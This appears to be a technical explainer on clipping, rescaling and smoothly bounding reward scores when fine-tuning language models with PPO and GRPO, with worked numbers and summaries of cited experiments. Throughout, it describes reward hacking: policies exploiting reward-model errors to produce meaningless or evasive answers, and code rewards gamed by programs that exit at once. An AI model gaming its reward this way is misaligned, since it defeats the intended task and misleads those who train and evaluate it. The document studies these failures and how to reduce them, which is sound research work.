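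Even with clipped rewards, the returns an Atari agent predicts vary widely in size because each return is a sum of many rewards. With a discount of 0.99, a game that gives a reward of 1 at every step has a return of about 100, and a game that gives a reward of 1 only once has a return of at most 1. Hessel and colleagues note that the size of the return depends on the size of the rewards, how often they arrive and how well the agent plays. In their runs, the average return that Pop-Art tracked exceeded 2,500 in Crazy Climber and never passed 15 in Bowling.

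A language model being fine-tuned usually gets one score per response, so clipping the score keeps the critic's target within [-1, 1], with two exceptions. First, in a conversation or a task with tools, the model may get a score at every turn, and ten clipped scores can add up to 10. Second, PPO usually subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at each token, and clipping the score does not limit that penalty. If the penalty's coefficient β is 0.1 and the log-probability of a response is 30 higher than under the reference model, the penalty is 3. The critic's target for the whole response is then -2, even with the top score of 1.

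### PPO with and without clipping

In *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained PPO on all 57 Atari games with and without reward clipping, three times in each setting. The highest possible score in these games ranges from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. PPO performed much better with clipping. Adding five techniques together for handling different reward scales let PPO without clipping recover most of the lost performance, but it still performed slightly worse than ordinary PPO with clipping.

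Symlog, one of the five techniques, made most of the difference. It changes only the critic's prediction targets, not the rewards. It replaces each target x with the natural logarithm of |x| + 1 and keeps the sign of x, so a target of 1,000 becomes 6.9. PPO also normalises its advantages, which already removes most of the effect of scale on the policy's update. The critic was therefore probably the main source of the trouble.

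A critic that predicts poorly can harm the policy in two ways. First, its errors make the advantages noisy. Second, in Atari agents the critic and the policy usually share most of their layers, so if the critic's gradient is 1,000 times as large as the policy's, the policy's gradient has almost no effect on those layers. Sullivan and colleagues' PPO capped the size of the total gradient at 0.5, but this shrinks both parts by the same factor, so the imbalance remains. A language model's critic is usually a separate network, so the harm there comes mainly from noisy advantages.

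The experiment is a limited guide to tuning because PPO had to use the same settings for all 57 games, and those settings came from an implementation that normally uses clipping. A customer who tunes one model on one task can rescale the scores to suit the settings. Sullivan and colleagues also tested four of the five techniques on 35 simulated control tasks with returns between 0 and 1,000, where the fifth does not apply. The four brought no general improvement, which suggests that PPO needs them only when reward scales vary widely.

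Other work on PPO also suggests that the scale of the rewards matters, rather than the hard limit. *DNA* (2022) trained PPO and a variant of it on five Atari games and found no advantage for clipping over normalising the rewards. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) divided rewards by the standard deviation of the accumulated returns, without a limit, and this more than doubled PPO's average reward on three simulated walking and hopping robots. The paper hypothesises that this helps because a new critic's predictions are small, so scaling rewards to a similar size balances the two in the advantage estimate. Clipping also keeps rewards moderate in size, but it removes differences between large scores.

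### How scale affects the advantage

Algorithms without a critic avoid these problems, but the size of a score can still affect the advantage. Suppose a designer scores right answers 1 and wrong ones -1 instead of 1 and 0. For a group with two right and two wrong answers, the results are:

| Scores | Score minus mean | Divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5, -0.5, -0.5, 0.5 | 1, -1, -1, 1 |
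| 1, -1, -1, 1 | 1, -1, -1, 1 | 1, -1, -1, 1 |

GRPO uses the last column, so the two scoring schemes give identical updates. Dr. GRPO uses the middle column, where the second scheme doubles the reward part of the update. Adam cancels most of a constant doubling, but the KL term does not double, so the KL penalty becomes half as strong relative to the reward.

In Dr. GRPO, clipping sets a firm limit on the advantage, since no score in [-1, 1] can be more than 2 from the mean. GRPO has its own limit. If one score is d above the mean of a group of G, the other scores must together be d below it. Their squared distances are smallest when they share that shortfall equally, which gives

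$$G\sigma^2 \;\ge\; d^2 + \frac{d^2}{G-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d}{\sigma} \;\le\; \sqrt{G-1}$$

The advantage therefore cannot exceed 1.73 in a group of four or 3.87 in a group of 16, however large the highest score is.

### One extreme score in a group

GRPO's limit prevents an extreme score from producing an enormous advantage, but the other responses in the group pay for it. Suppose four responses score 0, 0.5, 1 and 50:

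| Score | GRPO advantage, unclipped | GRPO advantage, clipped | Score minus mean, unclipped | Score minus mean, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -0.60 | -1.51 | -12.9 | -0.63 |
| 0.5 | -0.58 | -0.30 | -12.4 | -0.13 |
| 1 | -0.55 | 0.90 | -11.9 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 1.73 | 0.90 | 37.1 | 0.38 |

Without clipping, GRPO makes the first three responses less likely by nearly the same amount. The response that scored 1 is better than the one that scored 0, but their advantages differ by only 0.05. After clipping, the advantages differ by 2.41, and the response that scored 1 has a positive advantage.

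Clipping also ties the two highest scores. If the 50 came from a bug, training still reinforces the faulty response, but no more than the good one. If the 50 was an accurate measure of a far better response, clipping removes that information.

Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the extreme response has an advantage of 37.1 and can dominate the whole batch. Ratio clipping does not limit the first update. After reward clipping, the largest advantage in this group is 0.63 in absolute value. Reward clipping therefore makes updates much smaller in Dr. GRPO but mostly redistributes them in GRPO. The squares of GRPO's advantages always add up to G unless all rewards in the group are equal, because σ² is the average squared distance from the mean. In both GRPO columns of the table, they add up to 4.

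Clipping scores to [-1, 1] can make the update for a single response larger. Suppose a judge grades 16 responses from 0 to 10. One gets 0, five get 3, five get 6 and five get 9. The response with 0 has an advantage of -2.02. Clipping changes all the other scores to 1, so the advantage of the response with 0 becomes -3.87, the largest magnitude possible in a group of 16. Each of the others then has an advantage of 0.26.

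### Normalising over a whole batch

Some algorithms subtract the batch mean from each score and divide by the batch standard deviation, so one extreme score affects responses to every prompt. Suppose a batch has 128 prompts with eight responses each, and half of the responses score 1 and half score 0. The standard deviation is 0.5 and every advantage is 1 or -1. If one response scores 50 instead, the standard deviation rises to 1.62. The advantages of the ordinary responses shrink to 0.28 and -0.34, and the extreme response gets an advantage of 30. Under group normalisation, the same score would affect only the seven other responses to its prompt. Clipping the 50 to 1 restores the original advantages almost exactly.

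Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I*, compared the two kinds of normalisation on mathematics problems, using batches of this size and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. With scores of 0 and 1, training was steadier and final accuracy higher with group normalisation, while training with batch normalisation often collapsed when one score was much more common than the other in the batch. When they repeated the comparison on the 4-billion-parameter base model with scores of -1 and 1, batch normalisation worked well. They conclude that batch normalisation is sensitive to the scale of the reward.

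The paper's formulas do not support that conclusion. Changing 0 and 1 to -1 and 1 doubles every score and subtracts 1. Subtracting the batch mean removes the shift, and dividing by the batch's standard deviation removes the doubling, as in a group. The two schemes should therefore have produced the same advantages. The difference in results must have come from something else, such as the treatment of responses cut off at the length limit or chance variation between runs. The result is weak evidence that a customer should prefer -1 and 1 to 0 and 1.

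In another test, more directly relevant to clipping, Liu and colleagues found that the model soon answered nearly all the easy problems correctly, and the standard deviation of the scores fell quickly. Dividing by this small number enlarged the updates and made training unstable. Leaving out the division improved both stability and accuracy. On hard problems, the scores stayed more varied and the division made little difference. They also found that subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation was more robust than using the group's mean and standard deviation.

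Clipping can create the same conditions as easy problems. If a judge's grades are nearly all above 1, the clipped scores are nearly all 1, even if the original grades varied a lot. Dividing by the small standard deviation then magnifies the few scores that are not 1.

### How far the best policy can move

The KL penalty is where the limit on scores has a precise consequence. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for a response by exp(r/β)/Z(x), where Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses. If every score lies in [-1, 1], exp(r/β) is at most exp(1/β) and Z(x) is at least exp(-1/β). Therefore

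$$e^{-2/\beta} \;\le\; \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;\le\; e^{2/\beta}$$

The KL divergence is the policy's average of the logarithm of this ratio, so it is at most 2/β.

| β | Largest increase in a response's probability | Largest KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 times | 2 |
| 0.5 | 55 times | 4 |
| 0.2 | 22,026 times | 10 |
| 0.1 | 485 million times | 20 |

The limit on KL also applies before training reaches the best policy. With scores clipped to [-1, 1], training can raise the average score by at most 2, so any policy with a KL divergence above 2/β from the reference model has a lower objective than the reference model.

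Clipping also limits how far training can suppress a response. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful response 1% of the time, and the designer scores that response -50 and everything else 1. At β = 1, the best policy would practically never give the harmful response. If the -50 is clipped to -1, the best policy still gives it 0.14% of the time. A designer who needs stronger suppression has to lower β or filter the outputs separately.

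At small values of β, the limit offers little protection against rare errors. Take the earlier example of a bad response that the reference model gives once in a million attempts, and suppose that a bug gives it a score of 5. At β = 0.1, the effect of clipping depends on the scores of the other responses:

| Scores of the other responses | Share of the bad response, unclipped | Share of the bad response, clipped |
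|---|---|---|
| All 0 | nearly 100% | 2.2% |
| All -1 | nearly 100% | 99.8% |
| Half 1, half -1 | nearly 100% | 0.0002% |

In the first row, clipping reduces the gap between the bad response and the rest from 5 to 1. In the second row, the gap after clipping is still 2, the widest the range allows, and the resulting factor of 485 million is more than enough to make a one-in-a-million response dominant. This could happen on a prompt the model never solves, if the designer scores failures -1. In the third row, as in the previous section, clipping removes the bad response's lead over the right ones.

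These figures apply to algorithms that don't divide the scores by their standard deviation. In GRPO, a group scored 0, 0, 0 and 5 has the same advantages as one scored 0, 0, 0 and 1, so clipping would have no effect in the first row. Clipping reduces the effect of an extreme error in GRPO only when the group has at least three different scores, as in the group with the score of 50.

### Errors with heavy tails

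Without any limit on scores, the KL penalty can fail at every value of β. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for heavy-tailed scores. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a score above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, which means that for every t > 0, however small,

$$e^{tx}\,P(r > x) \to \infty \quad \text{as } x \to \infty$$

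A normal distribution has a light tail by this definition. Incomes and financial returns are common examples of heavy-tailed distributions, where a single case can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones.

The proof constructs a policy that behaves like the reference model nearly all the time but occasionally gives a response with an enormous score. Suppose the reference model's responses score above t with probability 1/t³, for any t of at least 1. The new policy raises this probability to 10/t without changing the relative frequencies among responses scoring above t or among the rest.

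| Threshold t | Probability of exceeding t, reference model | Probability of exceeding t, new policy | Rise in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | about 15 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | about 15 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | about 15 | 0.0003 |

As t grows, the extreme responses become rarer and their scores grow in proportion, so the average score rises by the same amount whatever the value of t. The KL divergence is roughly the new probability, 10/t, times the logarithm of the factor by which it has increased. That logarithm grows much more slowly than t, so the penalty approaches zero. Replacing the 10 with a larger number could raise the average score by any amount, still with almost no penalty.

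The policy in the last row behaves like the reference model 99.999% of the time, so if the extreme scores are errors, the intended reward hardly changes even though the scored reward has risen by 15. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The formula for the best policy fails in the same way when the score is heavy-tailed. It divides by Z(x), the average of exp(r/β), which is then infinite no matter how large β is. No best policy exists, because some other policy always achieves a higher objective.

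With clipped scores, Z(x) lies between exp(-1/β) and exp(1/β), so a best policy always exists. A low KL divergence also guarantees a small change in the average score. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that relates KL divergence to differences in probability, the average of scores in [-1, 1] can rise by at most

$$\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

That is 0.024 instead of 15 at the KL divergence in the last row of the table. Raising a policy's average score by 0.5 requires a KL divergence of at least 0.125.

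The limit has to apply to each score before averaging. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that passes the average score through a bounded function without limiting the individual scores. A policy can then nearly maximize this objective with a few enormous scores, while its KL divergence and its improvement in intended reward both stay near zero. Google's rule avoids this problem by clipping each scorer's output before averaging.

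### How likely is this failure in practice?

The theorem shows that the penalty does not rule out such policies, but training may never find them. A run that samples a few hundred thousand responses will not encounter a response with a probability of 1 in 10¹⁸. Kwa and colleagues also expect that training would more likely increase both the score and the KL divergence, which could still improve the intended reward. They are more worried about training programs that adjust β to hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. Once the average score is high, such a program can raise the score further by making rare exploits more extreme, and stay at the target by letting the quality of ordinary responses fall.

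One study tested whether the scores of real reward models have heavy tails, using two models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 texts by Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and the larger model's scores on Llama's texts looked roughly normal, which means light tails. It was unclear whether the larger model's scores on random tokens had heavy tails.

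Random samples provide little evidence about extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score as highly as possible. The best sequence they found was so improbable that producing it just 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35, and would raise the average score by less than 0.03. The exploits in the theorem, by contrast, need little KL divergence. A stronger search might still find some, since the researchers could examine only a tiny fraction of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

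For a typical trained reward model, clipping prevents a failure that nobody has clearly observed. Hand-written reward functions may be more prone to it. If a designer rewards faster code by the ratio of the old running time to the new one, a program that exits immediately without doing its work might run in a millionth of the time and score a million, unless the tests reject it.

Clipping that ratio to 1 would remove the danger but also defeat most of the purpose, since a program twice as fast as the original would score no higher than an unchanged copy. When the intended reward is itself heavy-tailed, clipping introduces a new error in place of the one it removes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks, where profits are heavy-tailed. Clipping them would give the agent the same score for an ordinary loss as for a ruinous one.

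### Bounded errors can still cause hacking

A reward function can still be unsafe when its errors are not heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the intended reward without limit when errors are light-tailed, but their proof also requires that the errors be independent of the intended reward and that the intended reward have no upper limit. This result seems to contradict the measurements by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which the intended reward rose and then fell as training continued. Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between the errors and the intended reward explains the difference, since the responses that a reward model overrates most also tend to be bad ones.

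An example from the paper shows how much it matters whether scoring errors are independent of quality. Suppose the intended reward follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores are exact for responses with an intended reward below -1 or above 1, and have a random error with a standard deviation of 2 for the rest. Although the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality, selecting responses with ever higher scores mostly selects mediocre ones with large positive errors, because an error of 8 is far more common than an intended reward of 8. The average intended reward of the selected responses approaches 1 (the paper gives 0, but among the mediocre responses, selection favours those with an intended reward near 1). If the errors had been independent of quality, this average would have grown without limit.

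The positive result requires a reward with no upper limit, so it does not apply to scores clipped to [-1, 1]. The most severe failures described earlier also did not involve large scores. For example, the arithmetic checker that accepted any response containing a word typical of program code returned only 0 or 1, so clipping would not have changed its scores.

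## Smooth bounding, rescaling and normalising compared with hard clipping

Hard clipping rewards the policy in full for every improvement up to the limit and for none beyond it. A reward model's errors usually grow gradually as the policy moves towards unfamiliar, high-scoring text, so it may be better to reduce the incentive gradually too. Other methods rescale the scores, with or without a limit.

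### Eight transformations

In the table, r is the raw score, μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores during training, and min and max are the lowest and highest scores so far. S is the sigmoid function, S(z) = 1/(1 + exp(-z)), which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at z = 0. The reference score, ref, is the reward model's score for another response to the same prompt, usually one from the reference model. The log-sigmoid uses a higher reference score, q. The slope is how much the transformed score rises per unit increase in the raw score.

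| Method | Formula | Slope | At the extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard clipping | max(min(r, 1), -1) | 1 inside the range, 0 outside | Stops at -1 and 1 |
| Fixed ceiling c | min(r, c) | 1 below c, 0 above | Stops at c, no lower limit |
| Running-range clipping | r limited to μ - s and μ + s | 1 inside the range, 0 outside | Stops, but the limits move |
| Running standardisation | (r - μ)/s | 1/s | No limit |
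| Min-max rescaling | (r - min)/(max - min) | 1/(max - min) | 0 at the lowest score so far, 1 at the highest |
| Log-sigmoid | log S(r - q) | 1 - S(r - q) | Approaches 0 at the top, no lower limit |
| tanh | tanh(r - ref) | 1 - tanh²(r - ref) | Approaches -1 and 1 |
| Preference as Reward (PAR) | S(r - ref) | S(1 - S), at most 0.25 | Approaches 0 and 1 |

The next table applies four of them to the same scores, with a reference score of 0 throughout.

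| Raw score | Hard clipping | Log-sigmoid | tanh | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -3 | -1 | -3.05 | -0.995 | 0.047 |
| -1 | -1 | -1.31 | -0.762 | 0.269 |
| 0 | 0 | -0.69 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1 | -0.31 | 0.762 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 1 | -0.05 | 0.995 | 0.953 |
| 6 | 1 | -0.002 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

The log-sigmoid is nearly a straight line for poor responses and nearly flat for good ones. PAR is flat at both ends, so the reward rises little when a very poor response becomes merely poor. The tanh curve is a rescaled sigmoid, since tanh(z) = 2S(2z) - 1. *Smooth Operator* (2026) compared sigmoid and tanh when training a vision-language model on spatial questions with numerical answers. The choice hardly affected accuracy, which was 59.97 with a sigmoid and 59.89 with tanh.

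Standardisation and min-max rescaling are linear at any given moment, so they keep the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. But min-max is sensitive to outliers. If ordinary scores run from 0 to 5 and a bug produces a 50, every ordinary gap becomes ten times smaller for the rest of the run. A percentile is less affected by outliers than a maximum. *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (2024), which tunes image generators, subtracts a moving average, divides by a moving 90th percentile and caps the result at 1, with no lower limit.

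### Where the log-sigmoid comes from

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive the log-sigmoid from a goal. They want the tuned model to write what the reference model would write if someone kept only its good responses. By Bayes' rule, that distribution is the reference model's probability times the probability that the response is good. An exponent of 1/β sets the strength of the effect:

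$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; P(\text{good} \mid x, y)^{1/\beta}$$

The best policy for a score u is proportional to π_ref exp(u/β), so the two match when u is the logarithm of P(good). A reward model trained on comparisons estimates the probability that one response beats another as the sigmoid of the difference in their scores. If "good" means better than a reference response that scores q, then P(good) = S(r - q) and

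$$u = \log S(r - q)$$

If one response would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%, training on the raw scores at β = 1 multiplies the odds of the second over the first by about 10, although few people could tell them apart. With the log-sigmoid, the factor is 1.01. At β = 0.1, the factors are about 11 billion with the raw scores and 1.09 with the log-sigmoid.

The derivation also suggests a way to combine two reward models. If the two judgments are independent, adding the log-sigmoids gives the log probability that a response is good in both respects. A response with a 90% chance of being helpful enough and a 90% chance of being harmless enough is then favoured over one with chances of 45% and 99%, by a factor of 1.8 at β = 1. Adding the raw scores would rate the two responses equally, because the second response's excellent harmlessness score would make up for its poor helpfulness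 score.

Wang and colleagues tested the method with PPO on a small PaLM 2 model, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They varied the KL penalty and compared policies at similar distances from the starting model. The transformed score gave higher win rates at every distance. Policies trained with it also less often formatted answers as lists or told people to consult a therapist or other professional, both of which the reward models scored too highly.

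### Why centring matters

Subtracting a reference score doesn't change the best policy if the score is otherwise unchanged, because a constant for each prompt cancels out. It matters a great deal if the score then passes through a curve such as a sigmoid. A reward model that scores two responses 0 and 1 is equivalent to one that scores them 5 and 6. If the reference response scores the same as the first response, subtracting its score before applying the sigmoid turns either pair into 0.5 and 0.731. Without the subtraction, the sigmoid turns 5 and 6 into 0.993 and 0.998, a gap about 55 times smaller.

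The arbitrary constant can differ between prompts, so no single reference score corrects for it. In Wang and colleagues' tests, centring alone made no difference, as the theory predicts, and the log-sigmoid without centring did worse than the raw score. For helpfulness, they set the reference score q at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt, estimated from 64 responses. For harmlessness, they used the score of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that".

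*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) applies a plain sigmoid without centring, but uses it with GRPO. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges small reward gaps again and hides some of the problem.

### The PAR experiment

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, which also proposed PAR. They tuned Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of rated responses. Their reward model matched the ratings on about 70% of test pairs. They set the KL coefficient to 0.005 and averaged PAR's sigmoid over ten reference responses per prompt.

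Each model trained for one pass through the data. DeepSeek-V3 then compared the tuned model's answers to the AlpacaEval 2.0 prompts with the starting model's. The win rates below are adjusted for length, and 50% means no improvement.

| Method | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| PAR | 70.8% |
| Min-max rescaling | 67.0% |
| Five reward models with averaged weights | 60.7% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
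| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Running-range clipping | 0% |

The model trained on raw scores had learned to hack the reward model. When asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, it produced a meaningless mix of technical and cosmic vocabulary. On another dataset, a model asked to compare the cost of a Caribbean holiday with that of a trip to Las Vegas described beaches at length and gave no prices.

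These figures are from the last checkpoint, when several methods had already collapsed. Fu and colleagues say that PAR has only a limited effect on the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit is that it keeps performance high for longer, so the exact stopping point matters less. In a second pass through the data, the win rates of min-max and the averaged reward models declined, while PAR's stayed high.

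Min-max and PAR both shrink the gaps between scores, which makes the KL penalty relatively stronger, and part of the benefit may come from that. But when Fu and colleagues trained on raw scores with β raised to 0.1, the run reached a raw score similar to PAR's and a lower win rate, so the shape of the curve seems to help as well.

The 47.6% for the log-sigmoid conflicts with the gains that Wang and colleagues reported. One possible reason is the KL penalty, because Wang and colleagues tried many strengths and Fu and colleagues compared the methods at one weak setting. Another is the high reference score, q. If q is 1 above the typical reference score, the slope at 3 above the typical score is 0.12 for the log-sigmoid and 0.05 for PAR, so the log-sigmoid still gives more reward for raising the score further. Neither study tested these explanations.

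A smooth bound still leaves an incentive to hack. Suppose the best honest response scores 3 above the reference and an exploit scores 10 above. PAR maps these scores to 0.953 and 1.000. At β = 0.05, the best policy multiplies the odds of the exploit over the honest response by 2.6, but at β = 0.005 it multiplies them by about 13,000. A fixed ceiling at 3 would give both responses the same score, so the reward would not favour the exploit at any β.

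Fu and colleagues also compared S(r - ref), the reward model's estimate of how often a response beats the reference, with how often DeepSeek-V3 preferred the response. The two agreed fairly well up to about 0.8 and then diverged. S(r - ref) reaches 0.8 when the raw score is only 1.4 above the reference, where PAR's slope is still 0.16, nearly two thirds of its maximum. PAR's reward therefore keeps rising with the raw score well after increases in that score have stopped being reliable.

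### A moving limit and a fixed one

The experiment that gave 0% for clipping used a range that moved with the scores, so its result doesn't apply to Google's rule. If the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, the range is -1 to 1. Once the policy has raised the mean to 6, the range is 5 to 7, and a score of 7 still gets a higher reward than a score of 6. The policy can keep raising its score forever, and the critic has to predict larger and larger rewards. Running standardisation keeps the rewards small but never stops favouring higher scores, and it also failed to prevent reward hacking.

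A fixed ceiling of 5 did reduce hacking in the same study. Without a ceiling, hacking began when the average raw score reached about 6. A fixed ceiling is closer to Google's rule, but a customer would have to divide the scores by 5 first. Clipping this reward model's raw scores at 1 would also have removed the differences between scores from 1 to 5, a range where higher scores were still useful.

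Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) tested clipping rewards to [-1, 1] in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their reward comes from a classifier that learns to tell sound reasoning from unsound, and its raw scores are unbounded. With GRPO on GSM8K, the model solved 57% of problems on the first attempt with clipping and 58% without, with overlapping intervals. They call clipping a secondary design choice. But their classifier keeps learning from the policy's latest responses, which can correct an exploit as it appears, so the result is weak evidence about clipping with a frozen reward model.

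### What the variance theorem proves

Fu and colleagues support PAR with a theorem about the return, the discounted sum of the rewards at each token, which the critic has to predict. If every token's reward lies between -1 and 1 and the discount γ is below 1, the return G satisfies

$$|G| \le 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{Var}[G] \le \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

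The second step holds because a quantity confined to an interval of width w has a variance of at most w²/4.

The theorem is correct but explains little. The experiments used a discount of 0.999, where the theorem limits the variance to one million. But each response gets only one score, between 0 and 1, so the score's variance already can't exceed 0.25. At a discount of 1, which is common when tuning language models, the theorem gives no limit.

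The condition on the rewards is also a problem, because each token's reward includes a KL term, -β log(π/π_ref), which is unbounded. Fu and colleagues assume that β is small enough to keep the total within range, but no positive β guarantees this for every policy. With β = 0.005, the KL term alone exceeds 1 only if the policy's and reference model's probabilities for a token differ by a factor of more than e²⁰⁰, which is very unlikely. But the last token's reward also includes the PAR score. If that score is 0.99, the total exceeds 1 once the last token is about 7.4 times less likely under the policy than under the reference model. The excess would usually be small, but the proof's condition would no longer hold.

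The argument doesn't depend on the sigmoid. Scores clipped to [-1, 1] are bounded too, so the theorem is a reason to prefer bounded rewards in general, but not to prefer PAR to clipping. An earlier version of the paper also claims that the sigmoid minimises the variance of the policy gradient among all increasing functions with values between 0 and 1. This is false, because halving the sigmoid gives another such function and cuts the variance to a quarter.

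The measurements are better evidence. The critic's error was smaller and steadier with PAR than with raw scores. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) found the same pattern in simulated robots, including a seven-joint arm. Capping only the penalty for high speed reduced the critic's error and restored much of the performance in settings where the uncapped reward failed. The paper compared performance across five random seeds but measured the critic's error on only one.

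### Smaller gains under GRPO

In a second set of experiments, Fu and colleagues tuned four models on Anthropic's helpfulness data, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. The table gives win rates at the end of training for some of the runs.

| Algorithm and model | Raw score | PAR |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, Gemma2-9B | 0% | Stable |
| PPO, Llama3.1-8B | Collapsed | Above 60% |
| A2C, Gemma2-2B | 40% | 74% |
| GRPO, Llama3.1-8B | 52% | 62% |
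| GRPO, Qwen3-4B-Base | 84% | 81% |

With GRPO, no run on raw scores collapsed, so PAR had less to prevent. On Llama3.1-8B, both GRPO runs showed reward hacking, though it was milder with PAR. Direct preference optimization, which uses no reward model in training, reached about 74% on that model.

One reason is that GRPO has no critic for large scores to disrupt. Another is that its normalisation undoes much of the flattening. Suppose three responses score 5, 6 and 7 above the reference:

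| Method | Transformed scores | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 5, 6, 7 | -1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| PAR | 0.9933, 0.9975, 0.9991 | -1.37, 0.36, 1.00 |
| Fixed ceiling of 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0 |

PAR shrinks the largest gap from 2 to 0.006, but dividing by the standard deviation enlarges it again, so the policy still gets a strong push towards the highest score. Hard clipping still has an effect after normalisation because it makes scores beyond the same limit exactly equal. Linear transformations have no effect if they use the same constants for the whole group. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that GRPO's normalisation cancels shifts and changes of scale but not nonlinear transformations.

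*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a related failure in agents that earn a small bonus for predicting what they will see next. The total bonus for an episode had a set limit, but the program standardised the rewards of up to 200 individual steps together, so the bonus could still dominate the advantages.

Subtracting the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, would preserve PAR's flattening, but Fu and colleagues did not test this combination. There is some independent support for leaving out the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) did so when training on a reward model's scores, and the responses became better and more varied. It argues that division amplifies noise when the scores are close together. A sigmoid pushes scores close together once a policy scores well.

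No independent group appears to have repeated the PAR comparison. Fu and colleagues checked one of their judges, GPT-5-nano, against human judgements. Two of the authors compared 200 pairs of responses by hand and preferred the tuned model in 70.0% and 71.5% of cases, while GPT-5-nano chose it in 68.5%. The check did not cover DeepSeek-V3, which produced the win rates in the main comparison.

### Mapping a score into [-1, 1]

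For a service that clips to [-1, 1], the customer's own code should bring the scores into the range first. The right formula depends on the kind of score:

| Raw score | Value to return |
|---|---|
| A grade between a and b | 2(r - a)/(b - a) - 1 |
| A reward model's score, trusted up to c above the reference | (r - ref)/c |
| The same, if higher scores still carry some information | tanh((r - ref)/c) |
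| A ratio, such as a speed-up, of at most M | log(r)/log(M) |
| A log-sigmoid u | 1 + u/2 |

The first formula converts a grade r between 1 and 7 into (r - 4)/3 and loses no information, because it divides every difference between grades by 3.

For a reward model, the important choice is c. The designer can have people grade responses from the starting model and from a stronger one, and find the score above which they no longer prefer higher-scoring responses. If that score is 5 and the reference response scores 2, c is the difference, 3. With the straight line, a response that scores 5 gets 1, and a response that scores 9 also gets 1 after the service clips it. With tanh, the response that scores 5 gets 0.76 and the one that scores 9 gets 0.98. The straight line is better if scores above 5 are mostly errors, and tanh is better if they are less reliable but still informative. Under GRPO,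 tanh does little to weaken the push towards high scores.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) found that PPO runs with looser clipping (a larger c) reached higher rewards later in training, and recommends loose clipping combined with other restraints. However, these rewards are the reward model's own scores, which the paper notes did not always agree with human evaluation.

Fixing the normalising mean and standard deviation before training is safer than updating them during training. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) describes PPO programs that estimate both from the initial policy and then keep them. Others, such as the code that *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduces, recompute them for each batch, so the same response can earn a different reward each time. Fixed constants also have to match what is being scored. *Segmenting Text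 and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) scored parts of responses separately, and a single mean and standard deviation for all parts failed because early parts scored much lower than later ones.

The logarithm suits scores that can vary by large factors. With M at 100, a program that runs twice as fast scores 0.15, one that runs ten times as fast scores 0.5, and one that appears to run a million times as fast is clipped to 1. But the logarithm also changes the goal. A guaranteed twofold speed-up now scores the same on average as an even chance of no speed-up or a fourfold one, although the gamble has a higher average raw ratio (2.5 compared with 2).

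A log-sigmoid needs its own formula because it is never positive and has no lower limit. Clipping it directly to [-1, 1] would erase all differences between responses that score more than about 0.54 below q. Applying the formula 1 + u/2 before clipping moves that threshold to about 4 below q.

When a reward combines several scores, each needs its own mapping before weighting. *FLOORA* (2026), a language model for architectural design, combined a reward model's unbounded score with rule-based checks that score from 0 to 1. Without normalisation, the reward model's score reached 28.7 and the score for correct geometry was only 0.38, with wide variation over three runs. Moderate rescaling gave consistently high scores on the checks. Google's clipping would stop the reward model from dominating the checks, but it would also make all of that model's scores above 1 equal.

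If all responses to a prompt have the same raw score, no mapping can separate them. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) tested remedies for prompts on which every response earns the same high reward. Changing the reward statistics was unreliable, and adding plausible wrong answers to the group worked best.
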